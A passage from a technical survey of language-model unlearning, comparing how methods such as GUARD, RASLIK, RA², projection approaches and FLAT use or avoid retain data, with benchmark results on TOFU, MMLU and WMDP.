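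The table gives the MMLU scores after the repair. The last column is the share of the original model's margin over guessing that remained.

| Noise level $\alpha$ | MMLU | Margin over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.55 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 80% |
| 0.35 | 0.37 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0% |

The researchers also repaired the small models from their language and arithmetic experiments. They counted a model as repaired once it had at least 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the retain test. At a noise level of 0.6, the language model needed about 35% of its pretraining corpus, and the arithmetic model needed about 20%.

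These percentages represent very different amounts of text. The language model had trained on about 2 billion tokens, so its repair took roughly 700 million. The arithmetic model had trained on about 100 million, so its repair took 20 million, one-fifteenth of the amount that failed to repair Gemma at the same noise level. The arithmetic model is smaller than Gemma, and it also had much less to recover, since its retain test covered only addition and subtraction and its repair data included thousands of such problems.

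Lee, Foote and colleagues suggest that Gemma's original pretraining corpus might have worked better, partly because it is more diverse. The benefit of diversity is plausible but untested, since they didn't compare narrow and broad repair data of the same size. Their results do show that heavier damage needs more data.

The two experiments are compatible because the retain data serves a different purpose in each. In the RA² runs, almost all of the model's knowledge is intact at the start, and the retain data only has to limit the side effects of a small update. In UNDO, the repair data has to restore whatever the shrinking disrupted. A company that removes medical knowledge with a light update to a few layers is closer to the first case. If it has to train so heavily that its model's general scores collapse, a few hundred passages are unlikely to restore them.

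### Weighting the forget examples

A retain set can also help decide how hard to train on each forget example. Some passages in the company's medical collection overlap heavily with biology that the model should keep, while others, such as tables of drug doses, may overlap very little. *GUARD* (Niu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures this overlap with the same gradient inner product that predicts the side effects of a forget step.

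GUARD needs the original model, a forget set and a retain set. It computes a gradient $g_i$ for each forget example and the average gradient $\bar g_r$ over the retain set. From these it calculates an overlap score $a_i$ and a weight $\omega_i$ for each of the $n_f$ forget examples:

$$a_i = \langle \bar g_r, g_i \rangle, \qquad \omega_i = n_f \, \frac{e^{-a_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-a_j/\tau}}$$

The weights average 1, and examples with more overlap get lower weights. The constant $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. Niu and colleagues set it to 0.03, compute the weights once, and multiply each example's forget loss by its weight throughout training.

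If three medical passages have overlap scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.03, GUARD gives them weights of 1.44, 1.03 and 0.53. To a first approximation, the first step of gradient ascent then raises the average retain loss by 35% less than it would with equal weights. If all three had the same score, every weight would be 1 and GUARD would change nothing. The method therefore depends on differences in score within the forget set, and a collection of very similar medical papers might not have many.

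In the main experiment, the researchers removed 400 question-and-answer pairs about 20 TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B. The table shows the percentage of word overlap with the correct answers. Before unlearning, the model scored about 98.5 on both sets.

| Method | Forget | Retain | Forget, with GUARD | Retain, with GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.32 | 0.18 | 2.10 | 22.40 |
| Gradient difference | 0.42 | 47.15 | 0.95 | 60.30 |
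| NPO with retain data | 35.20 | 78.50 | 33.80 | 89.30 |

GUARD more than halved the drop in retention with NPO, from 20 points to 9, and the model forgot slightly more of the forget set. Niu and colleagues describe the gain with gradient ascent as a 124-fold increase, but the starting score was almost zero and the model still lost over three-quarters of its retained answers. Plain gradient ascent doesn't train on retain data, so this result shows that choosing forget weights carefully is a weak substitute for a retain loss.

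Comparing GUARD with other ways of scoring forget examples supports its use of gradients. For every 100 points of forgetting, NPO lost 31.7 points on the retain set. Weights based on the similarity of text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) reduced this loss to 26.5 points, an approximate influence method reduced it to 19.1, and GUARD reduced it to 14.3.

The largest forget set in the experiments was MUSE's collection of *Harry Potter* books, with 1.1 million tokens. On MUSE's news articles, GUARD raised NPO's score on the retain questions from 37.2 to 50.0, compared with 55.2 for the original model, and hardly changed forgetting. But the model still scored 45.2 on questions about the forget articles, about 70% of the original model's 63.9.

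Niu and colleagues also prove that, for a single small step, GUARD balances forgetting and retention better than gradient ascent if the gradients meet a certain condition. When they checked random samples of the data, the condition held in 28% of trials on TOFU and 40% on the *Harry Potter* books. GUARD still improved retention in the full experiments, so the case for it is mainly empirical.

The company would have to compute one gradient for every forget and retain example, but only once, and Niu and colleagues describe the extra running time as small. It can instead score the forget examples against a sample of the retain data. NPO with GUARD scored 87.20 on retention using a random 20% of the TOFU retain set, compared with 89.30 using the full set and 78.50 for NPO alone. It scored 86.10 when GPT-4-written questions about other invented authors replaced the entire retain set.

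Only the scoring used the smaller retain sets. The unlearning run still trained on the full set, so these results don't show that a model can train on 20% of its retain data without losing much utility. Estimating an average gradient is also easier than protecting every subject, since a random fifth of TOFU's 3,600 retain pairs should have nearly the same average gradient as the full set.

Averaging the retain gradients can hide damage to one subject when the retain set covers many. For example, a forget passage's gradient might have an inner product of 5 with the 1% of retain passages about virology and zero with the rest, which gives an overlap score of 0.05. A second passage with an inner product of 0.1 with every retain passage scores twice as high, so GUARD gives it the lower weight, even though unlearning the first passage does 50 times as much damage to virology. One remedy would be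 to compute a separate average gradient for each subject the company wants to protect.

### Searching the training data for both sets

GUARD requires an existing forget set and retain set, but a developer may start with only a few unwanted outputs and a large training dataset. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces RASLIK, which searches the training data for both sets.

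RASLIK computes the gradient of an unwanted output and measures its cosine similarity to the gradient of every training example. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1, when the gradients point the same way, to −1, when they point in opposite directions. Examples with the highest similarity become the forget set, and those with the lowest become the retain set. If there are several unwanted outputs, RASLIK averages the results.

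Full gradients are too long to compare quickly, so RASLIK compresses each one into a sketch of 65,536 numbers. Each number is the inner product of the gradient with a random list of +1s and −1s. RASLIK then shuffles the numbers in a fixed order and scales the sketch to length 1. The inner product of two sketches approximates the cosine similarity of the original gradients. To search for opposing examples, RASLIK reverses the signs in the sketch of the unwanted output.

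With sketches, one gradient search through 52,000 examples took 42 seconds, compared with 6,480 seconds without them. Searches took 8 seconds using word matches and 6 seconds using text embeddings. Before the gradient searches, the researchers also had to compute and store a gradient for every training example. They limited this computation and storage by training small adapters and using only the adapters' gradients. For Pythia-2.8B, one of their two main models, each gradient then had 2.6 million numbers instead of billions.

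Choosing opposing examples as retain data makes sense if the aim is to avoid a conflict between the two losses. In the three-weight model, the sepsis passage had the gradient (5, 0, 0). If a training example has the gradient (−4, 3, 0), a retain step on it changes the weights by (0.04, −0.03, 0), which helps with forgetting by raising the loss on the sepsis passage by another 0.20.

But this example needs no protection, because the forget step already lowers its loss. The knowledge at risk is in passages such as the one about white blood cells, which has the gradient (4, 3, 0). Forgetting sepsis raised that passage's loss by 0.20, and the retain step on the opposing example would raise it by another 0.07. The white blood cell passage is harmless, but its cosine similarity to the sepsis passage is 0.8, so RASLIK could put it in the forget set.

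Liu and colleagues ran a comparison that isolates the choice of retain data. It keeps RASLIK's forget set but replaces its retain set with random examples from outside the target. They tested this on three mixtures of data:

- Howdy-Alpaca has 5,000 examples in which the greeting "Howdy!" leads to a science-fiction answer, mixed with 52,000 ordinary instructions.
- Virtual-Alpaca has 2,000 questions about an invented world, mixed with 20,000 ordinary instructions.
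- The last mixture combines TOFU's 4,000 questions with 22,000 ordinary instructions.

The table gives the results for gradient ascent with next-word prediction on the retain data. Scores measure word overlap with reference answers, so a good method has a low forget score and a high retain score.

| Data and model | RASLIK retain set: forget | RASLIK retain set: retain | Random retain set: forget | Random retain set: retain |
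|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howdy, OLMo-2-7B | 0.272 | 0.555 | 0.290 | 0.511 |
| Howdy, Pythia-2.8B | 0.084 | 0.166 | 0.086 | 0.165 |
| Virtual, OLMo-2-7B | 0.176 | 0.272 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| Virtual, Pythia-2.8B | 0.098 | 0.476 | 0.153 | 0.470 |
| TOFU, OLMo-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| TOFU, Pythia-2.8B | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The researchers repeated all six comparisons with a KL retain loss. Across the twelve comparisons, the model forgot more with RASLIK's retain set in ten, retained more in eight, and did both in six. This fits the calculation above, since opposing examples should help more reliably with forgetting than with retention.

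Small differences in these scores mean little. For instance, the researchers also tested Pythia on Howdy-Alpaca with a forget set taken directly from the labelled target examples and a retain set drawn at random from the rest. This procedure's retain score was 0.207 in one experiment and 0.147 in another, with the same model, data and unlearning method. That gap is larger than most of the retention differences between RASLIK's retain set and a random one.

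The retain test also consists of ordinary instructions, so it measures general skills rather than knowledge closely related to the target, where the choice of opposing examples would be most likely to cause problems. The largest sets in the two main experiments had 5,000 forget examples and 2,000 retain examples. That forget set is large, but its examples all teach one simple habit rather than a field of knowledge.

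A company that wants to preserve a model's knowledge of neighbouring biology would have more reason to look for harmless passages with a *high* similarity to the forget data. Gradient scores can find highly similar passages, but the company still has to decide which are harmless and how much forgetting to give up to protect them.

### What the candidate pool contains

RapidUn, another method that uses estimates of influence to weight its training examples, works with a fixed buffer of 120 retain examples. This small buffer keeps the compute needed for training low, but it limits how many subjects the examples can cover. If the company filled it at random, a subject that makes up 1% of the source would have a 70% chance of appearing at least once, and a subject that makes up 0.1% would have an 11% chance. Choosing the examples carefully can improve these odds, but 120 examples can't include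 one for each of a thousand drugs, organs and microbes.

A larger buffer helps only if the source contains the right material. RASLIK ranks the examples it receives, so it can't retrieve a harmless virology passage if, for example, a keyword filter has removed them all from the source. Similarly, GUARD can't detect that unlearning a forget example could damage the model's knowledge of virology if the retain set contains no virology.

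The original pretraining corpus is the most complete pool, but searching it would take a lot of storage and computing time, even for the developer who owns it. Each RASLIK sketch takes 0.25 megabytes, so sketches for a billion documents would fill about 250 terabytes. At the speed Liu and colleagues report for 52,000 examples, one search through a billion would take over nine days on a single processor. A developer could spread the work over many machines or search a sample of the corpus, though a sample may again miss rare subjects.

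Writing new examples can also fill the gaps. In the GUARD experiment, questions written by GPT-4 preserved about 70% of the method's gain in retention over NPO, even though they were based only on the general format and topic of the original retain set. Such questions are fairly easy to write for TOFU, which only asks about fictional authors. For medicine, the company would first need to list the neighbouring subjects it wants to protect, then write or collect examples for each one.

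## Using the same retain data more effectively

How the unlearning update uses a retain set partly determines which abilities the set protects. Two models can be trained with the same Wikipedia passages as retain data and get almost the same MMLU score, yet perform very differently on harmless questions that mention the forgotten field.

### Harmless questions that go wrong

Ling and colleagues used RMU to remove WMDP's hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. When they asked the model which pigment makes plants green, it correctly answered chlorophyll. When they added a note before the question saying that the prompt came from a review of biosecurity risks and that nobody needed operational instructions, the model wrote "This is a saaaa". With the same kind of note, the model answered a question about which blood cells carry oxygen with a sentence about people involved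 in accidents.

If a company removed medical knowledge from its model in this way, the model might fail when a user described a hospital stay and then asked for help with a tax form.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger appears. Unlearning can create such triggers by accident, because the forget loss disrupts the model's activations on all the forget text, including terms that also appear in harmless questions. If the retain text never contains those terms, the model isn't trained to handle them normally. The RMU model that produced gibberish whenever it read the word "Challenger" had the same problem.

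Random noise augmentation needs no extra retain text. During training, it adds a little random noise to the model's activations on the retain passages, so the model learns to respond normally even when a stray forget-set term shifts them slightly. Dang, Hoang and colleagues, who proposed the method, report that it makes unlearned models much more robust to such terms without weakening forgetting or retention.

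### Three tests of forget-adjacent utility

Forget-adjacent utility measures how well a model answers harmless questions like these. Let $x$ be a harmless question with the correct answer $y$, let $c$ be some material related to the forget set, and let $T(x;c)$ be a prompt that combines the two. The score $s$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Forget-adjacent utility is the average score:

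$$U_{\text{adj}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y,c}\big[\,s(\theta,\, T(x;c),\, y)\,\big]$$

The added material must leave both the question and its correct answer unchanged, and the answer must not reveal or help anyone to work out the forgotten knowledge. In October 2026, Ling and colleagues used three tests of this kind, all based on MMLU questions:

- Perturbed MMLU replaces one wrong answer option with a term from the forgotten field. In a question about scars, for example, one option becomes the name of a virus.
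- The mixed-query test puts a complete WMDP question and its answer before an MMLU question on any subject, such as algebra, and scores only the answer to the MMLU question.
- The harmful-cue test puts a short label before an MMLU question, even one about accounting. One version of the label describes the context as general biology and the other as a biosecurity risk. The score is the accuracy with the biosecurity label.

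The table gives their results for Zephyr-7B, in percent. The WMDP column is the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores, and a lower score means more forgetting. RMU-LAT adds adversarial training to RMU to make the forgetting harder to undo. RA² is the researchers' own method.

| Method | MMLU | Perturbed MMLU | After a WMDP question | Harmful cue | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
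| RMU | 56.4 | 51.5 | 29.4 | 50.0 | 27.0 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.5 | 24.6 | 42.2 | 30.6 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 55.7 | 43.0 | 56.2 | 28.3 |

RMU lowered the MMLU score by less than two points, but the model did only a little better than guessing when a WMDP question came first. RMU-LAT had the best MMLU score of the three methods and the worst score on every forget-adjacent test. A developer choosing by MMLU score would therefore have picked the method that did worst on harmless questions near the forgotten field.

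The original model scored three points higher on perturbed MMLU than on ordinary MMLU, probably because an out-of-place option is easy to rule out. Each score should therefore be compared with the original model's score on the same test. By that measure, RA² lost about half as much as RMU on the first two tests. Averaging over ten runs gave similar results. For example, after a WMDP question, RMU averaged 29.5% and RA² averaged 42.2%.

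The harmful-cue scores are less informative because that test is small. The RA² model answered about two more questions correctly than the original model, and the RMU model about two fewer. A finer measure compares how far unlearning moved the model's scores for the four answer options under each label. With RMU, the scores moved 1.44 units further under the biosecurity label than under the biology label, compared with 0.60 units for RA².

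These tests measure whether the surrounding text disrupts the model, much as SUITE's lexical questions measure whether single words do. They don't measure whether the model still knows the harmless subjects closest to the forget set. A model could answer algebra questions perfectly after a question about viruses and still have lost its knowledge of introductory virology.

### How RA² uses the retain data

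Ordinary text may never produce activations in the random direction that RMU uses, so the later layers receive input that they never learned to process. RA² instead pushes activations on forget text towards ones that retain text produces, which the later layers can still handle. On Zephyr-7B, it works as follows:

1. It runs Wikitext passages through the model and collects the activations at layer 7, one for each token. From a pool of 5,268, it picks 5,000 that are spread as widely as possible, each time choosing the one farthest from those it has already picked. These are the anchors.
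2. For 100 steps before unlearning, and then throughout it, each new batch of retain text moves the nearest anchors slightly towards the activations it produces.
3. For each token of forget text, it finds the three anchors closest in direction to the token's activation and trains the model to turn the activation towards them.
4. At layer 8, it trains the model to keep its original activations on retain text.

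Let $v$ be the layer 7 activation for a forget token and $r_j$ one of its three nearest anchors. The forget loss is

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\sum_j w_j\,\big(1-\cos(v, r_j)\big)\Big], \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\cos(v,r_j)}}{\sum_i e^{\cos(v,r_i)}}$$

Both sums cover only the three nearest anchors. If their cosine similarities to the activation are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the weights are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, and the loss is 0.32. The loss would reach zero only if the activation pointed in the same direction as all three anchors. Because the weights are nearly equal, the activation moves towards a local average of the anchors rather than towards a single one.

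The retain loss has the same form as RMU's but applies one layer above the anchors:

$$\ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\lVert h_\theta^{(8)}(x) - h_0^{(8)}(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $h_\theta^{(8)}$ and $h_0^{(8)}$ are the layer 8 activations of the current and original models. WMDP accuracy hardly changed without the forget loss, and MMLU accuracy fell to 26.8% without the retain loss.

The number of anchors also matters, even with the same retain text. When Ling and colleagues used 512 anchors instead of 5,000, MMLU hardly changed, but the score after a WMDP question fell from about 42% to 37%. Cutting the weight on the retain loss by about two-thirds had a similar but larger effect, lowering MMLU by 1.3 points and the score after a WMDP question from 43.0% to 29.3%, no better than RMU's. In both cases, most of the damage would not have been visible from MMLU alone.

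The anchors also have to be local. Pulling every forget token towards a weighted average of all the anchors raised WMDP accuracy from 29.4% to 47.1%, so the model kept most of the knowledge it was supposed to lose.

### Direction and strength

The clearest evidence that the direction of the update matters comes from an experiment that reversed only the sign of the forget loss, so that training pushed activations away from the anchors. The retain data, the retain loss and the size of the forget weight stayed the same. The table gives the results in percent.

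| Forget update | WMDP | MMLU | Perturbed MMLU | After a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the anchors | 30.6 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 44.6 |
| Away from the anchors | 29.3 | 57.2 | 24.9 | 25.9 |
| Towards the anchors, a third stronger | 28.1 | 56.1 | 54.7 | 32.6 |

Pushing activations away from the anchors gave slightly more forgetting and a slightly higher MMLU score, but reduced both forget-adjacent scores to chance. RMU scores much higher on perturbed MMLU, so its random direction is less harmful than pushing activations away from retain text.

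The last row shows that part of the gain is fragile. When Ling and colleagues made the update towards the anchors a third stronger, WMDP accuracy fell by 2.5 points, but the score after a WMDP question fell by 12 points. That left RA² only about three points ahead of RMU's average, and its advantage on perturbed MMLU was also small. A developer who needs very thorough forgetting may therefore gain less from RA² than the main results suggest.

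On Qwen3-8B, RA² forgot more than RMU on average and did better on MMLU and all three forget-adjacent tests. It scored 66.6% on MMLU, compared with 57.3% for RMU and 72.9% for the original model. After a WMDP question, RA² scored 50.6% and RMU 44.5%. The WMDP question thus lowered RA²'s score by 16 points and RMU's by 13, so RA² did better on this model because it caused less damage overall.

RA² isn't always the best method on its own. In a separate comparison, NPO produced about as much forgetting and scored 45.3% after a WMDP question, slightly higher than RA² in the main experiments, but only 54.2% on MMLU. Adding RA²'s anchors and retain loss to NPO raised these scores to 49.1% and 57.3%, with almost no change in forgetting. The anchors may therefore be more useful as an addition to other methods than as a replacement for them.

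Ling and colleagues also found that putting a harmless MMLU question before a hazardous one didn't restore the forgotten knowledge. The RA² model scored 29.6% on WMDP biology and 25.3% on cybersecurity with the MMLU question, compared with 29.3% and 27.3% without it.

For a large forget set, a developer may have to unlearn in batches. The researchers split WMDP's biology texts into four parts and unlearned them in sequence. Biology accuracy fell to 54.6% after the first part and 27.4% after the fourth, while MMLU accuracy fell from 57.4% to 53.3% between those stages. The side effects added up, but the model didn't collapse as it did when Zhong and colleagues added similar adapters together. The extra computation was modest, with a main RA² run taking about five minutes on one GPU, compared with under two for RMU.

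### Removing the directions that retain data uses

RMU and RA² both depend on a retain loss to counteract the side effects of the forget loss. Projection methods try to prevent those side effects by removing part of the forget update before applying it. They first use the retain data to find a set of directions to protect. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the projection is

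$$P = I - VV^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. Multiplying an update by $P$ subtracts its component along every protected direction and keeps the rest.

For the first two weights of the earlier example, the gradients are (5, 0) for the sepsis passage and (4, 3) for the passage on white blood cells. The forget step of (0.05, 0) raises their losses by 0.25 and 0.20.

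Suppose the white blood cell passage is the retain data. The protected direction is its gradient scaled to length 1, (0.8, 0.6). The forget step has a component of 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 in that direction, which is the vector (0.032, 0.024). Subtracting this vector from the forget step gives the projected step (0.018, −0.024). With the projected step, the loss on the white blood cell passage changes by 0.018 × 4 − 0.024 × 3 = 0, and the loss on the sepsis passage rises by 0.018 × 5 = 0.09.

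In the earlier example, a retain step with weight $\lambda = 0.8$ gave exactly this result. With one retain passage, projection amounts to finding the right retain weight automatically at each step. With many passages, it can do more because it protects each direction separately. An ordinary retain loss is an average, so it can stay constant while the model gets worse on some passages and better on others.

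Forgetting and retention still conflict under projection, which reduced forgetting by almost two-thirds in this example. If the retain data also included a passage with the gradient (0, 5), the protected directions would span the whole two-dimensional space and projection would leave no update. A real model has far more dimensions, so it has more room for both forgetting and retention.

### Projection based on gradients

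Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, apply this projection to the gradients of existing unlearning methods. They prove that a small update leaves the loss on every retain example unchanged to first order if and only if it is orthogonal to all the retain gradients. They measure orthogonality after rescaling each weight as the optimizer does, because common optimizers take larger steps for some weights than for others. The projected forget update gives the most forgetting of any update of the same length that meets this condition.

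Storing a gradient for every retain example isn't feasible in practice, so the method builds up a small set of directions from batches of retain data during training. It projects only the updates to the last few blocks, the final normalization and the output layer, and it keeps any part of the forget update that would lower the retain loss. Because the directions come from a KL retain loss, this protection can begin only after the first update.

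The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, with the other authors as the retain set. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how easily the model reproduces the correct answers. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.89 on the forget set and 0.87 on the retain set.

| Method | Forget | Retain | Forget, with projection | Retain, with projection |
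|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| SimNPO | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| UNDIAL | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.79 |

Projection more than doubled UNDIAL's retain score without weakening forgetting, and improved both scores for SimNPO. It helped gradient difference and NPO much less, and both still lost most of the retained answers. The guarantee holds only for small steps and for directions in the estimated set, so many steps can still add up to serious damage.

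The gains were smaller when the researchers removed WMDP's cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. Gradient difference brought WMDP accuracy close to chance with or without projection. Projection raised the unlearned model's MMLU score from 47.7% to 49.4%, but the original model scored 58.5%. With another method, WGA, projection raised MMLU from 25.5% to 55.0% but also prevented much of the forgetting. WMDP accuracy was 38.2% with projection and 24.6% without it, and the higher figure is not far below the original model's 44.5%.

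### Projection based on activations

Wang, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) protect activations instead of losses. Their method inserts a small adapter after the feed-forward part of selected blocks. The adapter multiplies the activations by a matrix that starts as the identity, so at first it changes nothing. Unlearning then adds an update $\Delta U$ to this matrix.

To find the directions to protect, the researchers put the retain activations side by side as the columns of a matrix $H_R$ and compute the eigenvectors of $H_RH_R^\top$. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how much the retain activations use it. They protect every direction whose eigenvalue is at least a threshold $\gamma$ and build a projection $N$ onto the rest. If they replace the update with $\Delta U N$, its total effect on the retain activations has an upper limit:

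$$\lVert \Delta U N H_R \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\gamma}\;\lVert \Delta U N \rVert$$

This limit holds for an update of any size because the adapter is a matrix multiplication, whereas gradient-based protection holds only for small steps. The update also leaves the activations for text outside the retain set unchanged if they are a mixture of protected directions.

To forget, the method finds a change to each forget activation that would make the original answer more likely, then moves the activation in the opposite direction. A single formula gives the best adapter update, with no further training. As with gradient projection, protection can block forgetting, because if $N$ removes everything from the forget activations, no permitted update can change them.

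Wang, Liu and colleagues tested three values of the threshold $\gamma$ on TOFU, removing 1% of the authors from a small model, Phi-1.5B, with other fictional authors and Wikitext as retain data. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 0.001 protected more directions and slightly weakened forgetting. Raising it to 0.1 lowered word overlap on the retained authors from 0.92 to 0.91 and hardly improved forgetting. Retention fell substantially when they removed the projection. For WMDP, they used only Wikitext as retain data, and Zephyr-7B lost 12 points on MMLU with the same method. So the projection alone didn't guarantee good retention when the forget set covered a whole field.

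### A subspace from harmless questions in the same field

General text may miss the directions that matter most for harmless knowledge near the forget set. Ronchetti (2026) makes this criticism of earlier projection methods in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, and instead builds the protected directions from harmless questions in the same domain. These questions come from 2,076 of the 2,595 pairs in ConceptGuard, a dataset that matches each hazardous request with a harmless one from the same field. Ronchetti kept the other 519 pairs for testing.

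The method collects the activations that enter a weight matrix while the model processes the harmless questions. It then protects as many of the strongest directions as are needed to account for a chosen share of the activations' total squared length, usually 95%. In an analysis based on 100 questions, these directions took up an average of only 8% of the available dimensions in the last quarter of the layers, where Ronchetti applied the method, leaving 92% free for unlearning.

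The main version, Projected LoRA, trains a small adapter by gradient ascent on 800 of WMDP's cybersecurity passages. Before each activation $h$ reaches the adapter, the method multiplies it by $P$ to remove the protected directions, so the adapter can respond only to what remains.

The table gives results before and after unlearning with the 95% threshold, in percent. "Hazardous requests" is the share of the 519 hazardous test requests that the model answered instead of refusing.

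| Model | Hazardous requests | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

Qwen refused far more hazardous requests but still answered almost as many WMDP questions correctly as before. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts. SmolLM3, which already rarely refused anything, hardly changed.

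Granite is the only model that lost much hazardous knowledge, and it also lost almost three-quarters of its MMLU margin over guessing. It still answered 99.8% of the harmless test questions, but that score counts any answer that isn't a refusal, even a wrong one. On Qwen, training without the projection also caused no measured loss on these questions, so the score can't show how much harmless knowledge the projection protected.

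### Knowledge missing from the retain data

All these methods protect only what the retain data represents. For projection based on activations, the gap is easy to locate. Any activation $h$ splits into a part $h_\parallel$ within the protected directions and a remainder $h_\perp$. The projected update $\Delta W P$ has no effect on the first part:

$$\Delta W P\, h = \Delta W\, h_\perp$$

If the company's retain data covers enzymes well, $h_\perp$ is small for text about enzymes, so the update hardly changes the model's response to that text. If the retain data leaves enzymes out, $h_\perp$ may be large, and the update can change the model's response to that text as much as its response to forget text.

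Projection can cause damage that the original forget step would not. In the two-weight example, suppose a passage about enzymes is missing from the retain data and has the gradient (0, −5). The original forget step of (0.05, 0) doesn't affect its loss, but the projected step of (0.018, −0.024) raises it by 0.12. For a passage with the gradient (0, 5), the projected step would lower the loss by the same amount. Projection shortens the update from 0.05 to 0.03, so it may well reduce the average damage to missing knowledge, but it doesn't control which missing knowledge is damaged.

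Including a subject in the retain data may not protect it, because these methods usually preserve only the strongest directions. Suppose 1% of the retain tokens concern enzymes, and their activations all lie in a direction that no other text uses. If all activations have the same length, this direction accounts for 1% of the total, and a method that keeps only enough directions to cover 95% could leave it out. A company that cares about a rare subject would need to give it more weight or set a threshold for each subject.

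Ronchetti's measurements show that coverage can build up slowly. In the middle layers of the four models, the directions needed to reach the 95% threshold took up 4.0% of the dimensions with 10 harmless questions, 16.0% with 100 and 26.6% with 500. Larger samples kept adding directions that smaller ones had missed, and even 500 questions can cover only a fraction of a field like medicine.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested coverage by reducing the number of Wikitext examples in their TOFU experiment. Utility and retention stayed largely stable after moderate cuts but fell when few examples remained. Forgetting hardly changed. A moderate sample therefore seems to capture the directions that general text uses most. But as in the volume test with RA², every subset was general text, so the effect on harmless virology is unknown.

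RA² has a similar limitation. Its anchors come from Wikitext, so if the passages contain little about viruses, the activations of forget tokens about viruses move towards those of other subjects. Harmless virology text produces activations similar to those of the forget tokens, so its activations are likely to move too. The later layers may then process the text smoothly but treat it as being about something else. RA² could therefore have lowered the virology score, as RMU did, without the drop being visible in its MMLU average.

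Same-domain data, such as harmless questions about security and biology, may do little to represent history or law, which could explain why Granite lost so much of its MMLU score. Combining general and same-domain text would protect more directions but leave fewer for forgetting. Ronchetti's results for Granite show this tradeoff. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99%, which protects more directions, brought MMLU back from 32.3% to 43.3%, but accuracy on the hazardous questions also rose, from 28.1% to 33.3%.

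## Unlearning without retain data

Retain-free methods don't train on retain data. Some change the model's weights using only the forget set, while others leave the weights unchanged and block certain answers. Both kinds avoid collecting examples for every subject near the forgotten field, but they still need another way to keep the model from losing other knowledge.

### Reasons to avoid retain data

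One reason is cost. Bae, Lee and Yang (2026), in *CURaTE*, list the retain sets that other methods need on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Retain examples |
|---|---|---|
| RETURN | Private details about real people | 150 |
| TruthfulQA | False information | 817 |
| ScienceQA | School subjects such as biology | 1,827 |
| TOFU | Fictitious authors | 3,800 |

These sets are small, and some took little work to build. The RETURN set has five questions about each of 30 people, and GPT-4o wrote the TruthfulQA set. Elsewhere, the paper gives the size of the TOFU set as 400 examples. The argument that retain data takes too much work to build is much stronger for a whole field, where the data must cover many more neighbouring subjects.

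Collecting retain data also delays unlearning, and during the delay the model can still output the information to be removed. Training on the retain data adds little to the delay. On RETURN, gradient ascent took an average of 196 seconds per batch of requests, and gradient difference, which adds a retain loss, took 230 seconds.

Wang, Liu and colleagues note that storage, privacy and access limits often prevent developers from using the complete retain set, so they have to use a substitute.

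A badly chosen substitute can also bias the model. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) argue in *SHRED* that training on a retain set pulls the model towards the set's domain. One example is the NPO model that learned the answers to its retain questions while losing other knowledge of the same subjects.

### Replacement answers

*LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, October 2024) introduced FLAT, an early attempt to avoid both retain data and the fast collapse that gradient ascent causes. FLAT pairs each forget question with a replacement answer, such as "I don't know" or a reply that leaves out the unwanted information. Training makes the replacement more probable and the original answer less probable.

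Let $P_e$ be the average probability that the model gives the tokens of the replacement answer, and $P_f$ the same average for the original answer. One version of the loss is

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(P_f) - \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(P_e)$$

If the model starts with $P_f = 0.9$ and $P_e = 0.1$, the loss is 0.31, and it falls to −0.31 if training swaps the two probabilities. Because both probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, the loss can't go below −0.38, whereas the loss in gradient ascent has no lower bound.

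The model learns from the replacement answers how to respond to forget questions, but the loss doesn't measure its responses to anything else. If the company trains its model to answer "I don't know" to thousands of medical questions, the model may start giving that answer to biology questions too.

Wang, Wei and colleagues report strong forgetting and high utility with FLAT on the first *Harry Potter* book, TOFU and MUSE's news articles, but they didn't test it on a whole field. WMDP's forget corpora are plain documents, so a developer would have to turn them into prompts and answers before using FLAT.

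### Forgetting only some of the words

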